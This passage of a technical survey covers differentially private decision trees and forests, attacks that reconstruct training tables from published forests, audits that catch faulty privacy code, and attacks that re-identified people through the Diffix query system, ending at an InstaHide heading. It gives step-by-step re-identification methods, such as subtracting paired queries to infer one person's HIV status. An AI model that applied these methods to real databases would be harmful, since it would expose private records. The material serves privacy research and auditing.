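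Numeric attributes such as salary also need a threshold. If the program considered only values that occur in the data, a split at age 68 would reveal that somebody is 68. Friedman and Schuster instead used the exponential mechanism to choose an interval between neighbouring values, since every threshold within an interval divides people in the same way, and then picked a random point inside it. This takes a separate query for each numeric attribute, and the program also counts the people at each node to decide whether to stop splitting. In a tree with five levels, each query gets a tenth of the total ε if no attribute is numeric, but a fortieth if six are.

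### A budget for 10,000 records

Suppose a collector has 10,000 records and wants a tree of depth 5 with a total ε of 1. To save ε, the program skips the count used to decide when to stop splitting and makes a single private choice at each node. It needs five rounds to choose the splits and a sixth to count the classes in the leaves, so dividing ε equally gives each round 1/6.

For every 12 more people a split classifies correctly, the program is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to choose it. A difference of 12 people hardly matters at the root, which has 10,000, but a node on the fifth level has only about 625, so the program will often choose a split there that is 2% worse than the best.

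The tree has 32 leaves with about 312 people each. The class counts in each leaf get Laplace noise of scale 6, which has a standard deviation of 8.5. If a leaf holds 187 people of one class and 125 of the other, the noise makes the smaller class look larger about once in 10,000 times. If it holds 160 and 152, this happens 22% of the time, but the wrong label misclassifies only eight more people.

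The noise would affect a deeper tree much more. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves with about ten people each, and the eleven rounds raise the noise scale to 11. A leaf with seven people of one class and three of the other would get the wrong label 41% of the time. With a million records, the same leaves would hold almost a thousand people each, and the noise scale would still be 11.

Private ID3 would do worse on this data. With ten attributes, it needs 51 rounds of counting even without the redundant counts, and the noise on the leaf counts would have a standard deviation of 72.

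### Trees with random questions

In 2009, Geetha Jagannathan, Krishnan Pillaipakkamnatt and Rebecca Wright used ε only for the leaf counts, not for the splits. Their program picks the attributes and thresholds at random without looking at the data, then sorts the records into the leaves and adds Laplace noise to the class counts there (described in Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues, 2025, *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*).

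A single tree of this kind predicts badly, so the program grows several and combines their votes. Each tree uses every record, so the program has to divide ε among them. Jagannathan and colleagues recommended ten trees, or five for datasets of fewer than 500 records. With 10,000 records and a total ε of 1, ten trees of depth 5 would have noise of scale 10 on leaves of about 312 records.

The program could instead train each tree on a separate tenth of the people and give each tree the full ε. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes this as more accurate. But Fletcher and Islam point out that it makes no difference for leaf counts, because the noise scale falls from 10 to 1 while the number of people in each leaf falls from 312 to 31.

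Fletcher and Islam compared Jagannathan and colleagues' random forests with Friedman and Schuster's trees on seven datasets at ε = 1, and the random forests made better predictions overall. The noise had removed much of the benefit of choosing questions carefully, and having several trees vote improved predictions more. But randomly chosen questions explain those predictions poorly. *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes a later variant that releases only the most common class in each leaf, and notes that the rule applied to a given person arises by coincidence. A lender could use such a forest to reject an applicant but would struggle to give a meaningful reason.

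### If nobody trusts the collector

Suppose a collector in the local model wants to count the yeses to one question among 10,000 people, with ε = 1. Under randomised response, each person tells the truth with probability p = e/(1 + e), or 0.73, and the count has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}{2p-1} = \frac{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.197}}{0.462} \approx 96.$$

A trusted collector who adds Laplace noise to the true count gets a standard deviation of 1.4.

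For the tree with six rounds, the untrusted collector could ask a different sixth of the people in each round, so that everybody answers once with the full ε. The count for a leaf of 312 people would then have a standard deviation of about 240. To match the relative precision of the trusted collector, the untrusted one would need almost 8 million people instead of 10,000, and still more to count all the leaves at once.

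Some arrangements fall between the two models. For example, several hospitals might each hold their own patients' true records but not want to show them to one another. In 2000, the same year as Agrawal and Srikant's paper, Yehuda Lindell and Benny Pinkas published a cryptographic protocol that lets such parties run ID3 jointly and learn nothing except the result. Blum and colleagues observed that the protocol does not make the result safe to reveal. Later methods also add noise. Wang, Dick and Balcan (2020), in *Scalable and Provably Accurate Algorithms for Differentially Private Distributed Decision Tree Learning*, let each data holder do part of the search for a good split, which reduces communication and noise. They also proved that the tree's error goes to zero as the dataset grows. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) gives each party in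 a joint computation its own ε.

### How accurate private trees are

Fletcher and Islam's survey, which appeared as a journal article in 2019, sorted ten methods into bands from "very low" to "high" accuracy. Most of the methods that choose their splits from the data were in the two lowest bands, and Jagannathan and colleagues' random forest was in the middle. Three methods rated high, but each had a catch:

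- One used a weaker definition of privacy, which protects a person's values but not the fact that they are in the dataset.
- One needed a large set of public records from the same population.
- The third was Fletcher and Islam's own forest, and its privacy proof contained a mistake. Naoise Holohan found the mistake while the method was being added to IBM's privacy library. The library now uses a different mechanism, and Fletcher and Islam published a note about the error.

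None of the three, then, had a sound proof of ordinary differential privacy using private records alone.

On the Adult data, always predicting the lower income is right about 76% of the time. *Lumberjack* (Lebeda, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers on private forests with data-driven splits typically claim 79% to 82% accuracy. An ordinary tree trained on only six of the attributes reached 83.4% in a 2009 experiment by Liu, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham. The private forests thus kept about two-fifths to four-fifths of the ordinary tree's gain over the 76% baseline, and the proofs for these methods have gaps.

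Lebeda and colleagues improved on this by keeping the random questions and using part of ε to decide where to stop asking them. Each tree can be up to 100 levels deep, and the program cuts off branches that contain too few people. A simple method would compare a noisy count with a threshold at every node, but each person would then affect up to 100 counts, so the Gaussian noise would have to grow by a factor of √100, or 10.

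The number of people can only fall on the way down a branch, so their program first checks nodes halfway down. If a node there has enough people, so do all the nodes above it, and if it has too few, so do all the nodes below it. Either way, the program only has to repeat the step on the remaining half of the branch. Each person affects at most seven checks instead of 100, so the noise grows by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

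The smallest group that the program can reliably distinguish from an empty one shrinks as ε grows. For a single tree with 100 levels and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 494 people at ε = 0.1, 58 at ε = 1 and 17 at ε = 4. Smaller datasets therefore get shallower trees, unless ε is larger.

Lebeda and colleagues tested the method on Adult and four larger sets of Californian census data. The datasets ranged from 49,000 to 379,000 people, and ε from 0.5 to 8. At every ε, their forests were more accurate than all the earlier private forests they tested. At moderate ε, they were often more accurate than a single ordinary tree trained without privacy protection, but remained less accurate than an ordinary forest trained without it.

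Other recent methods use boosted trees, in which each new tree is trained to correct the errors of those before it. *Privacy-Preserving Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) attributes the poor accuracy of earlier private versions to loose limits on one person's influence, which led to too much noise, and to a poor division of ε between the trees. *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* (2022) reports better accuracy than earlier private forests and boosted trees on a range of datasets.

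Peinemann, Kirschte and colleagues (2023) proposed S-BDT, a method that works at much smaller values of ε. It picks the questions at random and adds Gaussian noise to the leaves. On Adult, it matched the best earlier private boosted trees with 30% less ε, for ε up to 0.08. On Abalone, a dataset of about 4,000 records, the reduction was 50% for ε up to 0.5. These figures compare private methods with each other, so they do not show how close S-BDT comes to ordinary boosted trees.

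### The 2000 scheme and private trees compared

| | Scheme of 2000 | Private tree, trusted collector | Private tree, local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees true data | Nobody, except that users send their class label unaltered | The collector | Nobody |
| What gets noise | Every attribute value | Counts and choices of split | Every answer, including the class |
| What it promises | A minimum width for an interval, judged from the noise alone | One record changes the probability of any tree by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ | The same limit for everything a person sends |
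| Against whom | An attacker who knows only the noise distribution | Anyone who sees the tree, but not the collector | Anyone, including the collector |
| Cost in accuracy | At "100% privacy", up to 5 points on three test functions and 15 on two, with 100,000 artificial records | Often none compared with one ordinary tree, for the best forests at moderate ε and 49,000 records or more; still behind ordinary forests | For a yes-or-no count of 10,000 people at ε = 1, about 68 times the noise of a trusted collector |

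The accuracy figures in the last row come from different data, so they cannot be used to rank the schemes. The 2000 scheme kept its accuracy with noise that protects users very little under the later definition.

### What the proof requires in practice

The program must not take the range of an attribute from the data. If it set the upper limit for age to the highest age present, the tree could reveal the age of the oldest person. Fletcher and Islam recommend a range that would suit any population, such as 0 to 120, even if the oldest person in the data is 96.

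Random thresholds work poorly when the range is wide. If salaries might run up to 10 million, a threshold picked at random from the range will usually lie above everyone's salary and separate nobody. Lebeda and colleagues demonstrated this on 10,000 artificial points with two attributes. Random trees of depth 10 separated the classes well when the stated ranges were 0 to 5 and 0 to 4. When the ranges were a thousand times wider, the trees failed to separate the two main classes, even without noise. Their own trees still worked because they can use many more thresholds in the part of the range where people are.

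The rule for stopping has to be private too. An ordinary tree stops splitting a group when all its members belong to the same class. Suppose everyone under 25 in a lender's data is a high risk, so the program always stops there. If the lender adds one low-risk 22-year-old, the program may continue splitting that group. The resulting tree is possible with the extra person and impossible without them, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. Blum and colleagues avoided this problem in 2005 by leaving the check out of their version of ID3.

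Lebeda and colleagues found the exact check in eight works published between 2014 and 2023, and at least one privacy problem in every method they examined that builds forests with data-driven splits. Some methods took their candidate thresholds from the data, while others did not account for the privacy loss from resampling records or calculated the sensitivity from the records. Some of these mistakes would be easy to fix, but the published ε does not hold until they are.

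Choosing the program's settings can also leak information, because a designer who trains with several numbers of trees and keeps the best result uses the data each time. Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, found that the best number of trees for S-BDT ranged from 60 to 6,000, depending on the dataset and ε, and that the usual private ways of choosing settings raise ε by a factor of two to three. Their program instead decides when to stop by looking at noisy sums that the training has already produced, which does not increase ε because it only post-processes those sums. This was less accurate than tuning on the data without counting the privacy loss. It was more accurate than using a fixed number of trees for predicting numbers, but for predicting classes it was more accurate only when ε was small.

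The definition covers only what the program outputs, and an attacker may be able to observe more. Kirschte and colleagues trained S-BDT at ε = 0.1 on tables of about three records and measured how long each run took. An attacker could use the time alone to detect the presence of one particular record in 29% of cases, with false alarms in only 0.2%. At that false alarm rate, ε = 0.1 should limit detection to about 0.22%. One record affects the running time much more in a table of three than in a table of thousands, so this is an extreme test. But an attacker who can make the program repeat its training can collect many timings. Kirschte and colleagues rewrote the program so that its steps do not depend on the values in the records, which made training 1.6 to 69 times slower.

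## 2012 to 2026: recovering training data from a published tree or forest

A lender can keep its records private and still publish a model trained on them. Agrawal and Srikant planned to send their decision tree to every customer's computer. Their tree was trained on noisy records, so it could expose no more than those records did, but a tree trained on true records lacks that protection. In 2012, researchers began measuring how much a published tree reveals about its training data. By 2024, they could reconstruct entire small training tables from a random forest.

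### Two small trees

Popular software stores the number of training records of each class in every leaf of a tree. For the six loan applicants, a tree can start with age or with salary, because the two splits scored equally well. If the lender publishes both trees, a reader sees these counts:

| Tree | Leaf | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | Under 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Age first | 25 or over, salary under 50K | 1 | 0 |
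| Age first | 25 or over, salary 50K or more | 0 | 2 |
| Salary first | Salary under 50K | 3 | 0 |
| Salary first | Salary 50K or more, under 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Salary first | Salary 50K or more, 25 or over | 0 | 2 |

Anyone who knows that a 43-year-old neighbour is among the six and has a high-risk rating can learn from the age-first tree alone that the neighbour earns less than 50K.

That tree doesn't show how many of the three youngest applicants earn 50K or more. The number could be anything from zero to three, so four tables fit the tree if we record only which side of each threshold a person is on. The salary-first tree shows that exactly one high-risk applicant under 25 earns 50K or more, so only one table fits.

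Combining trees is harder when there are more attributes. Suppose a third tree shows that one of the three youngest applicants owns a home. The counts don't show whether the homeowner is the one who earns 50K, so two tables again match the counts. With a hundred people and twenty attributes, the attacker has to link thousands of such counts.

### What one tree leaves open

Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin showed in 2012 how to turn a single tree into a "probabilistic dataset", a table in which each cell lists the values one person could still have for one attribute. The attacker follows each branch to its leaf, crosses out the values that the splits exclude, and writes one row for each person in the leaf. The researchers scored the attack by the share of each cell's uncertainty that remained, averaged over the table. If an attribute has six possible values and the tree narrows it to two, the cell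 keeps log 2/log 6, or 39%, of its uncertainty.

Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, pointed out that this average treats all attributes alike. Take a record with one attribute that has two possible values and another that has three, so that six records are possible. Learning the first attribute leaves three possibilities and learning the second leaves two, but the old score is 0.5 in both cases. They measured the uncertainty of the whole table instead. If all records that fit are equally likely, the share left by a tree is

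$$\frac{\sum_j C_j \log_2 m_j}{n \log_2 m},$$

where $C_j$ is the number of people in leaf $j$, $m_j$ the number of possible records that would land there, $n$ the number of people and $m$ the number of possible records in total.

Their example has four people and 36 possible records. The tree puts two people in a leaf that 16 of those records could reach, one in a leaf that 8 could reach, and one in a leaf that 12 could reach. That leaves 14.6 of the original 20.7 bits of uncertainty about their records, or 71%.

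Ferry and colleagues also compared trees grown one question at a time with trees optimised as a whole. At the same accuracy, the optimised trees were often smaller and leaked less.

### Rebuilding the table from a forest

A forest contains far more counts than a tree. In *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024) attacked forests they had trained with scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The attacker has the trees and their node counts, and knows the number of records and the possible values of each attribute.

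They wrote the search as a constraint program, a list of unknowns and of rules that the unknowns must obey, and gave it to a general-purpose solver. The unknowns are every person's attributes, every person's class, and the leaf that each person reaches in each tree. The main rules are:

- Each person belongs to exactly one class.
- The people assigned to a leaf must match its published count for each class.
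- Anyone assigned to a leaf must satisfy every condition on the path to it.

The last rule links the trees, because the same person has to fit one leaf in every tree. The paper proves that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, but solvers can handle many cases in practice.

Random resampling complicates the search. By default, scikit-learn trains each tree on its own sample, drawn from the original records with replacement. With 100 records, a given person has a 37% chance of being absent from a tree's sample, a 37% chance of appearing once, and an 18% chance of appearing twice. A count of three could then mean three people or the same person three times. The attack adds an unknown for the number of times each person appears in each tree, and looks for the table that makes these numbers most probable. If $b_{tk}$ is the number of times that person $k$ appears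 in tree $t$, and $p_b$ is the probability of appearing $b$ times, the solver maximises

$$\sum_t \sum_k \log p_{b_{tk}}.$$

The tests used three datasets: COMPAS, with 7,206 offenders from Florida; the Adult census data; and about 30,000 credit card customers from Taiwan. The researchers reduced each to between 15 and 22 yes-or-no attributes, drew 100 people at random, and trained forests of 1 to 100 trees. To score a reconstructed table, they matched its rows to the true rows with the fewest possible differences, then counted the share of attributes that were wrong.

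Without resampling, the error reached zero on all three datasets for the deepest forests. For 100 trees of unlimited depth, the solver took about 100 to 200 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. With resampling, the attack recovered about 90% to 95% of the data, and more trees did not help beyond a certain point. Given the best possible guess at who appeared in which tree, the attack came close to full recovery, so uncertainty about the resampling was limiting it.

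For comparison with the 90% to 95% figure, Gorgé and colleagues report that random guessing gets 74% to 79% of the attributes right on the same datasets and score. Guessing does this well partly because the scoring pairs each guess with a similar true row.

The tables were also small. Without resampling, the attack rebuilt up to 1,500 COMPAS records with almost no error in about two hours. At the measured growth rate, all 7,206 would take about 30 hours. Tests on the other two datasets stopped at 750 and 500 records because the problem had become too large for the solver's Python interface. A table of millions of bank customers is far too large for this version of the attack, but that computational limit does not guarantee privacy.

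An attacker who already knew some attributes of everyone in the table recovered the remaining attributes more accurately, but knowing some people's entire records barely helped in recovering other people's.

Later studies have used the attack to test other ways of releasing trees. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers an owner who releases several trees that are about equally accurate. Trees that classify people very differently leaked more than similar ones. We would expect this from the loan example, where the second tree helped because its splits came in a different order. *TimberStrike* (2025) attacks federated systems, where several data holders train boosted trees together without pooling their records. On a diabetes dataset, the full attack reached a reconstruction accuracy of 72% to 89%, depending on the system and the depth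 of the trees.

### The same attack on private forests

Gorgé and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2024 attack, then tried it on forests with a proven privacy guarantee, the random forests of Jagannathan and colleagues. In these forests, each tree's leaf counts cover everyone in the data, and only those counts are noisy. With T trees, the noise on each count has scale T/ε.

In the new version of the attack, the true counts are also unknown. Each published count equals a true count plus noise, and the true counts in every tree must add up to the number of people. Among the tables that fit, the solver looks for the one with the most probable noise. Larger Laplace noise is less probable, so this is roughly the table with the least total noise. If the age-first tree for the six applicants had published 4, 1 and 2, the attacker would know that the noise adds up to +1. The most likely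 explanation is that one count is too high by one and the others are correct.

They trained forests on 100 people from each of the three datasets, with 1 to 30 trees, depths of 3, 5 and 7, and ε from 0.1 to 30. They repeated each setting five times and gave the solver up to two hours of computing time. For ten trees of depth 5, the share of wrong attributes was:

| ε | Noise scale per count | Adult | COMPAS | Credit cards |
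|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Random guess | | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The attack did worse than guessing at ε = 0.1, somewhat better at ε = 1, and much better from ε = 5 upwards.

More trees did not always help the attacker, because ε is divided among the trees. On COMPAS with ε = 1 and depth 5, the error was 0.15 for five trees and 0.28 for twenty. Hiding the number of people made little difference at larger values of ε, since the noisy counts in each tree add up to roughly that number and the attacker can average over the trees. With ten trees of depth 5 and ε = 5, hiding it raised the COMPAS error only from 0.07 to 0.09.

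In the detailed results, a few forests predicted better than a constant answer and still gave the attacker no advantage, although the abstract says that the only forests "fully robust to our attack" predicted no better than that. The exceptions were either single trees or forests of 20 or 30 trees. Accuracy in these comparisons was measured on the 100 people in the training data, so it is weak evidence of how well a forest would do on anyone else.

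The small sample explains much of the conflict between accuracy and protection. At ε = 0.1, a ten-tree forest has noise of scale 100 on every count, as large as the 100-person dataset, so it could not have been useful. With 50,000 people, the noise would be the same but the counts would be hundreds of times larger. The best private forests described earlier, built from datasets of about 49,000 records or more, were often as accurate as an ordinary tree at moderate ε. Results from 100 people therefore can't show that useful private forests must leak.

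The random guess is also a weak baseline because it ignores how common each value is. As with Warner's survey, someone who knows only the population shares can do much better by always guessing the more common answer. A forest that revealed only these shares, as private forests are meant to, would let an attacker beat the random guess without exposing anyone in particular. A better test would match the reconstructed table to 100 other people from the same dataset and measure how much worse it fits them.

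A failed attack is only weak evidence of privacy. A single tree of depth 3 on COMPAS gave an error of 0.25 at ε = 30, worse than guessing, because very many tables fit the counts in its eight leaves and the solver returns one of them. But at ε = 30 the published counts are almost always exact, so an attacker who knew the other 99 people could work out which leaf the last person is in. On Adult, a single tree of depth 7 gave a lower error at ε = 1 than at ε = 30 (0.17 against 0.25), although the noisier counts contain less information.

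### What success each ε allows

In 2022, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes proved a limit on reconstruction under differential privacy in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, assuming the strongest possible attacker, who knows every record except the target's. Gorgé and colleagues nevertheless wrote later that differential privacy "does not (at least directly) provide theoretical protection" against reconstruction.

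Call an attack successful if its guess is close enough to the target's record, by whatever standard we choose. Let κ be the best success rate that anybody could achieve without the target's data, by guessing from knowledge of the population and of the other records. Then

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\kappa + \delta.$$

If the owner trained the model without the target's record, the attacker would succeed with probability at most κ, because the model would contain nothing about the target beyond what the other records imply. Success depends on the output, so putting the record back can multiply this probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ.

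The same argument applied to failure gives another limit. With δ = 0, the attacker's chance of failing can't drop below e^(−ε)(1 − κ). Taking whichever limit is lower gives these success rates:

| ε | Best guess right 50% of the time | Best guess right 1% of the time | Best guess right once in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 82% | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
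| 5 | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 99.998% | 99.996% | 2.2% |
| 20 | No useful limit | No useful limit | No useful limit |

The middle column might describe an attacker who wants all of someone's yes-or-no attributes, when 1% of people share the most common combination. At ε = 1 the attacker will almost always fail. At ε = 5 the guarantee would permit near-certain success. Someone whose record is very hard to guess, such as a person with a long and unusual medical history, keeps some protection even at ε = 10. (These limits use the add-a-person version of the definition, as the private forests do, so the first column is a little looser than the rule for odds given earlier.)

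Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) tightened the limit in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*. DP-SGD is the standard private way to train neural networks. At each step it caps the influence of every record and adds Gaussian noise. For a single release with Gaussian noise and a privacy loss of μ, the tighter limit on success is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \mu\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ, turning a probability back into a position on the bell curve. With μ = 1, which corresponds to ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker whose best guess is right 1% of the time can succeed at most 9% of the time. The simpler formula would allow about 80%. The authors also built an attack on DP-SGD whose success closely matched their limit, so there is little room to tighten it further. An owner who publishes only ε and δ may therefore be making the protection against reconstruction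 look weaker than it is.

By the same reasoning, the expected share of a person's attributes that the attack gets wrong on a private forest is at least e^(−ε) times what it would be if that person had been left out of the training data. Suppose the attack did no better than random guessing on people who were left out, which on COMPAS means an error of 0.21. The guarantee would then allow the error to fall to 0.19 at ε = 0.1, 0.08 at ε = 1 and 0.001 at ε = 5. The lowest errors Gorgé and colleagues found on COMPAS at these values of ε, over all forest sizes and depths, were 0.21, 0.12 and 0.07.

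So partial success at ε = 1 doesn't contradict the proof, and at ε = 5 the proof guaranteed almost no protection for records this easy to guess. The result is still a useful warning to anyone who treats ε = 5 or 10 as strong protection because companies often choose such values. The attack's success also doesn't seem to come from a faulty proof, since Lebeda and colleagues don't list the method of Jagannathan and colleagues among the flawed ones.

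### When the code does not match the proof

A proof covers an algorithm, and people run programs. A single slip in the program can leave the published ε with no connection to the real protection. Auditors look for such slips by attacking the program themselves. The definition implies that no test can detect a person's presence too reliably: if a test wrongly reports the person in a share FPR of the runs without them (the false positive rate), it can correctly report them in at most a share

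$$\text{TPR} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

of the runs with them (the true positive rate). An auditor who finds a test that beats this limit has shown that the claimed ε is wrong.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, did this to the published code for a method called Backpropagation Clipping. The code trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵. That ε was about 30 times smaller than earlier methods had achieved.

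They added one image to the 60,000 training images, with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner to make it easy to detect. Then they trained 100,000 networks with the extra image and 100,000 without it. They counted the image as present if a network's error on it was below a fixed threshold. This test gave 174 false alarms and 4,922 correct detections. With that many false alarms, the claimed guarantee allowed only about 216 correct detections. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79.

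The cause was that the program divided by the batch size twice. It averaged errors over batches of 4,096 images before capping each image's contribution, so that contribution was already 4,096 times smaller. The code then divided the cap by 4,096 again when calculating how much noise to add, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The method's developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise, which made the network much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier privacy programs with very similar mistakes.

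They needed 200,000 networks only to prove that ε was as high as 2.79. They estimate that 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 with 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor. Failing to reject it would have proved little, though, because the guarantee covers every possible image and they had tried only a few.

Detecting smaller errors requires more precise audits. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) tests programs that generate artificial records with a privacy guarantee. One program added the wrong amount of noise, and the audit measured an ε of 2.03 when the stated value was 1, and 3.92 when it was 2. An audit that usually finds only half of the true ε would have measured about 1 in the first case and missed the error.

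Training thousands of models takes too much compute when the models are large, so *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) shows how to audit with a single run. The auditor includes or omits each of many test records at random, trains once, and guesses which ones were included. In one of the paper's examples, 1,439 of 1,510 guesses were right, or about 20 right for each wrong one. That ratio would give an ε of about 3, but after allowing for chance, the auditor can prove only that ε is at least 2.675.

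*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) presents the reconstruction attack on private forests as an audit of this kind. The attack shows concretely what an attacker could recover, but it is not a sensitive test for bugs. At ε = 0.1, it would reveal a bug only if its error were more than about 10% below the error for people left out of the training data, and at that setting it usually did worse than guessing.

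An audit from outside also doesn't show where the mistake is. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) look inside the program instead. Their tool runs the program on a dataset and records the outcome of every noisy step, then runs it again with one person added or removed, feeding in the same recorded outcomes. Any part of the program that should depend only on those outcomes must behave identically in both runs. If it doesn't, true data has bypassed the noise. The tool also compares how much the inputs to each noisy step changed with the program's declared sensitivity. They used it on 12 open-source privacy libraries, including the IBM library on which Gorgé and colleagues built their forests, and found 13 violations.

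## 2018 to 2026: later schemes that hid data without a proof

If a program has a privacy proof, an auditor can show that the code violates the guarantee, and the developers can then fix it. Several prominent systems of the last decade had no such proof. Their designers argued, much as Agrawal and Srikant had in 2000, that undoing the noise or the mixing would be too hard.

### Diffix: noise tied to the question

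Diffix is a commercial system that sits between an analyst and a database of true records. The German startup Aircloak developed it with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. The analyst asks for counts in SQL, the standard database language, and Diffix adds noise to each count it returns. Analysts may ask as many questions as they like. A differentially private system can't allow this, because the ε values of its answers add up. Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2018), in *Diffix-Birch*, argue that this limit on questions severely reduces the usefulness of differential privacy.

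If a system adds fresh noise to every answer, an analyst can repeat a question and average the noise away. Diffix therefore computes the noise from the question itself, so the same question always gets the same answer. For every condition in a query, such as "age = 37", it adds two random numbers with variance 1. One depends only on the text of the condition, and the other also depends on which people the query selects. A query with three conditions therefore gets noise with a total variance of 6. Diffix also withholds counts of fewer than about four people. Aircloak reported that CNIL, the French data protection authority, had found that the system provided the level of anonymity EU law requires.

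The noise for each condition hinders Dinur and Nissim's linear program, which needs counts for random groups. If an analyst defines a group by listing its members, the scheme adds noise for each member, and the total noise grows with the square root of the group's size.

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, found a way to select a random group with a single condition. They wanted to learn which loans in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank had status C. One of their queries multiplies each client's number by 2, raises the result to the power 0.7, and counts the client only if the third decimal digit is below 5. It would include client number 2,018, whose result is 334.3226, but exclude 2,007, whose result is 333.0459. These digits are unrelated to the loans, so the group is close to random. Changing the multiplier, the exponent and the digit gave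 3,500 different groups.

Diffix added noise of standard deviation 4 to its answers to these queries. Cohen and Nissim then looked for the list of loan statuses that fitted the answers with the least total error. They did this for four ranges of client numbers, containing 455 loans in all, and recovered every loan's status correctly.

The composition rule explains why. Each client was in about half of the 3,500 groups. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4, those 1,750 counts have a total privacy loss μ of √1,750/4, or about 10.5. That is more than two and a half times the loss for one attribute in the 2000 scheme at "100% privacy". Diffix had no privacy budget to limit the total loss.

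The attack required a list of client numbers. In a simulation of Diffix, Cohen and Nissim used the same method to find which of 100 possible numbers were in use. They identified 11 of the 12 that were, with no false positives.

They carried out the attack in Aircloak's bounty programme, which offered up to $5,000 for successful attacks. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened next. Aircloak banned mathematical functions on columns that mostly identify single people, such as client numbers. In a second bounty programme in 2020, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman applied the same trick to taxi passengers' pickup latitudes, a column the ban didn't cover. They inferred passengers' payment methods with over 95% accuracy. They also recovered about 90% of the social security numbers in full by asking for sums of one digit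 at a time. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions, which blocks this trick but not necessarily other ways of making random groups.

### Noise that reveals the answer

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used the noise itself as evidence. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old from his postcode in a medical database, and wants to know whether he has HIV. She asks two questions:

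- How many people in this postcode don't have HIV?
- How many people in this postcode who are not 37 don't have HIV?

If Bob has HIV, neither count includes him, so both queries select the same people. The noise for their shared conditions is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Only the noise for "not 37" remains, with a variance of 2. If Bob doesn't have HIV, the first group has one more member, and Diffix draws different noise for the shared conditions. The difference then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 6. (The paper's worked example gives 4, but its general formula gives 6.) A difference far from zero therefore suggests that Bob doesn't have HIV.

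One such pair is weak evidence, so the stronger version of the attack adds conditions that exclude nobody, such as "not aged 15" in a database of adults. Each condition produces new noise, so ten conditions give the attacker ten differences. If Bob has HIV, the differences are all the same apart from rounding. Otherwise they vary. Without rounding, ten equal differences are certain if Bob has HIV and practically impossible if he doesn't, so no finite ε could describe the protection.

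Gadotti and colleagues tried this on four datasets, assuming that the attacker knew some of each person's attributes:

| Dataset | Attributes known | Correct, where the attack judged it could work | Correct, all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10 | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| Credit card applications | 15 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| US census | 40 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Phone locations (synthetic) | 6 | 91.3% | 91.3% |

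They ran these tests on their own implementation of Diffix, built from its published description. The attack worked equally well on the Adult data after they replaced the secret values with random ones, so it doesn't rely on guessing the more common answer. It took a median of 304 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries was 91.7% accurate on the 55% of people it could target.

When Gadotti and colleagues published an early version of the attack, Diffix's designers acknowledged it but replied that real datasets rarely meet its assumptions. Gadotti and colleagues responded with the stronger version of the attack, which checks whether its assumptions hold before guessing. They also suggested monitoring queries for suspicious patterns, charging for each query, and greatly restricting the query language.

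The designers eventually narrowed the language. *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that offers little more than counts of people in groups. The designers concede that it provides weaker anonymity than differential privacy with a low ε, but claim far better utility because it has no privacy budget. They tested it against every attack they knew of, which can't rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

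A program can help find attacks that people have missed. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) starts with sets of queries, keeps and alters the ones that work best, and trains a classifier to guess the secret from the answers. Against Diffix, its attacks matched or beat those that experts had designed by hand. According to *QueryCheetah* (2024), attack researchers have studied Diffix more than any other real system of its kind. They did so partly because Aircloak invited them to. A rival product with no published failures may have had less scrutiny.

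### InstaHide: mixed images with flipped signs

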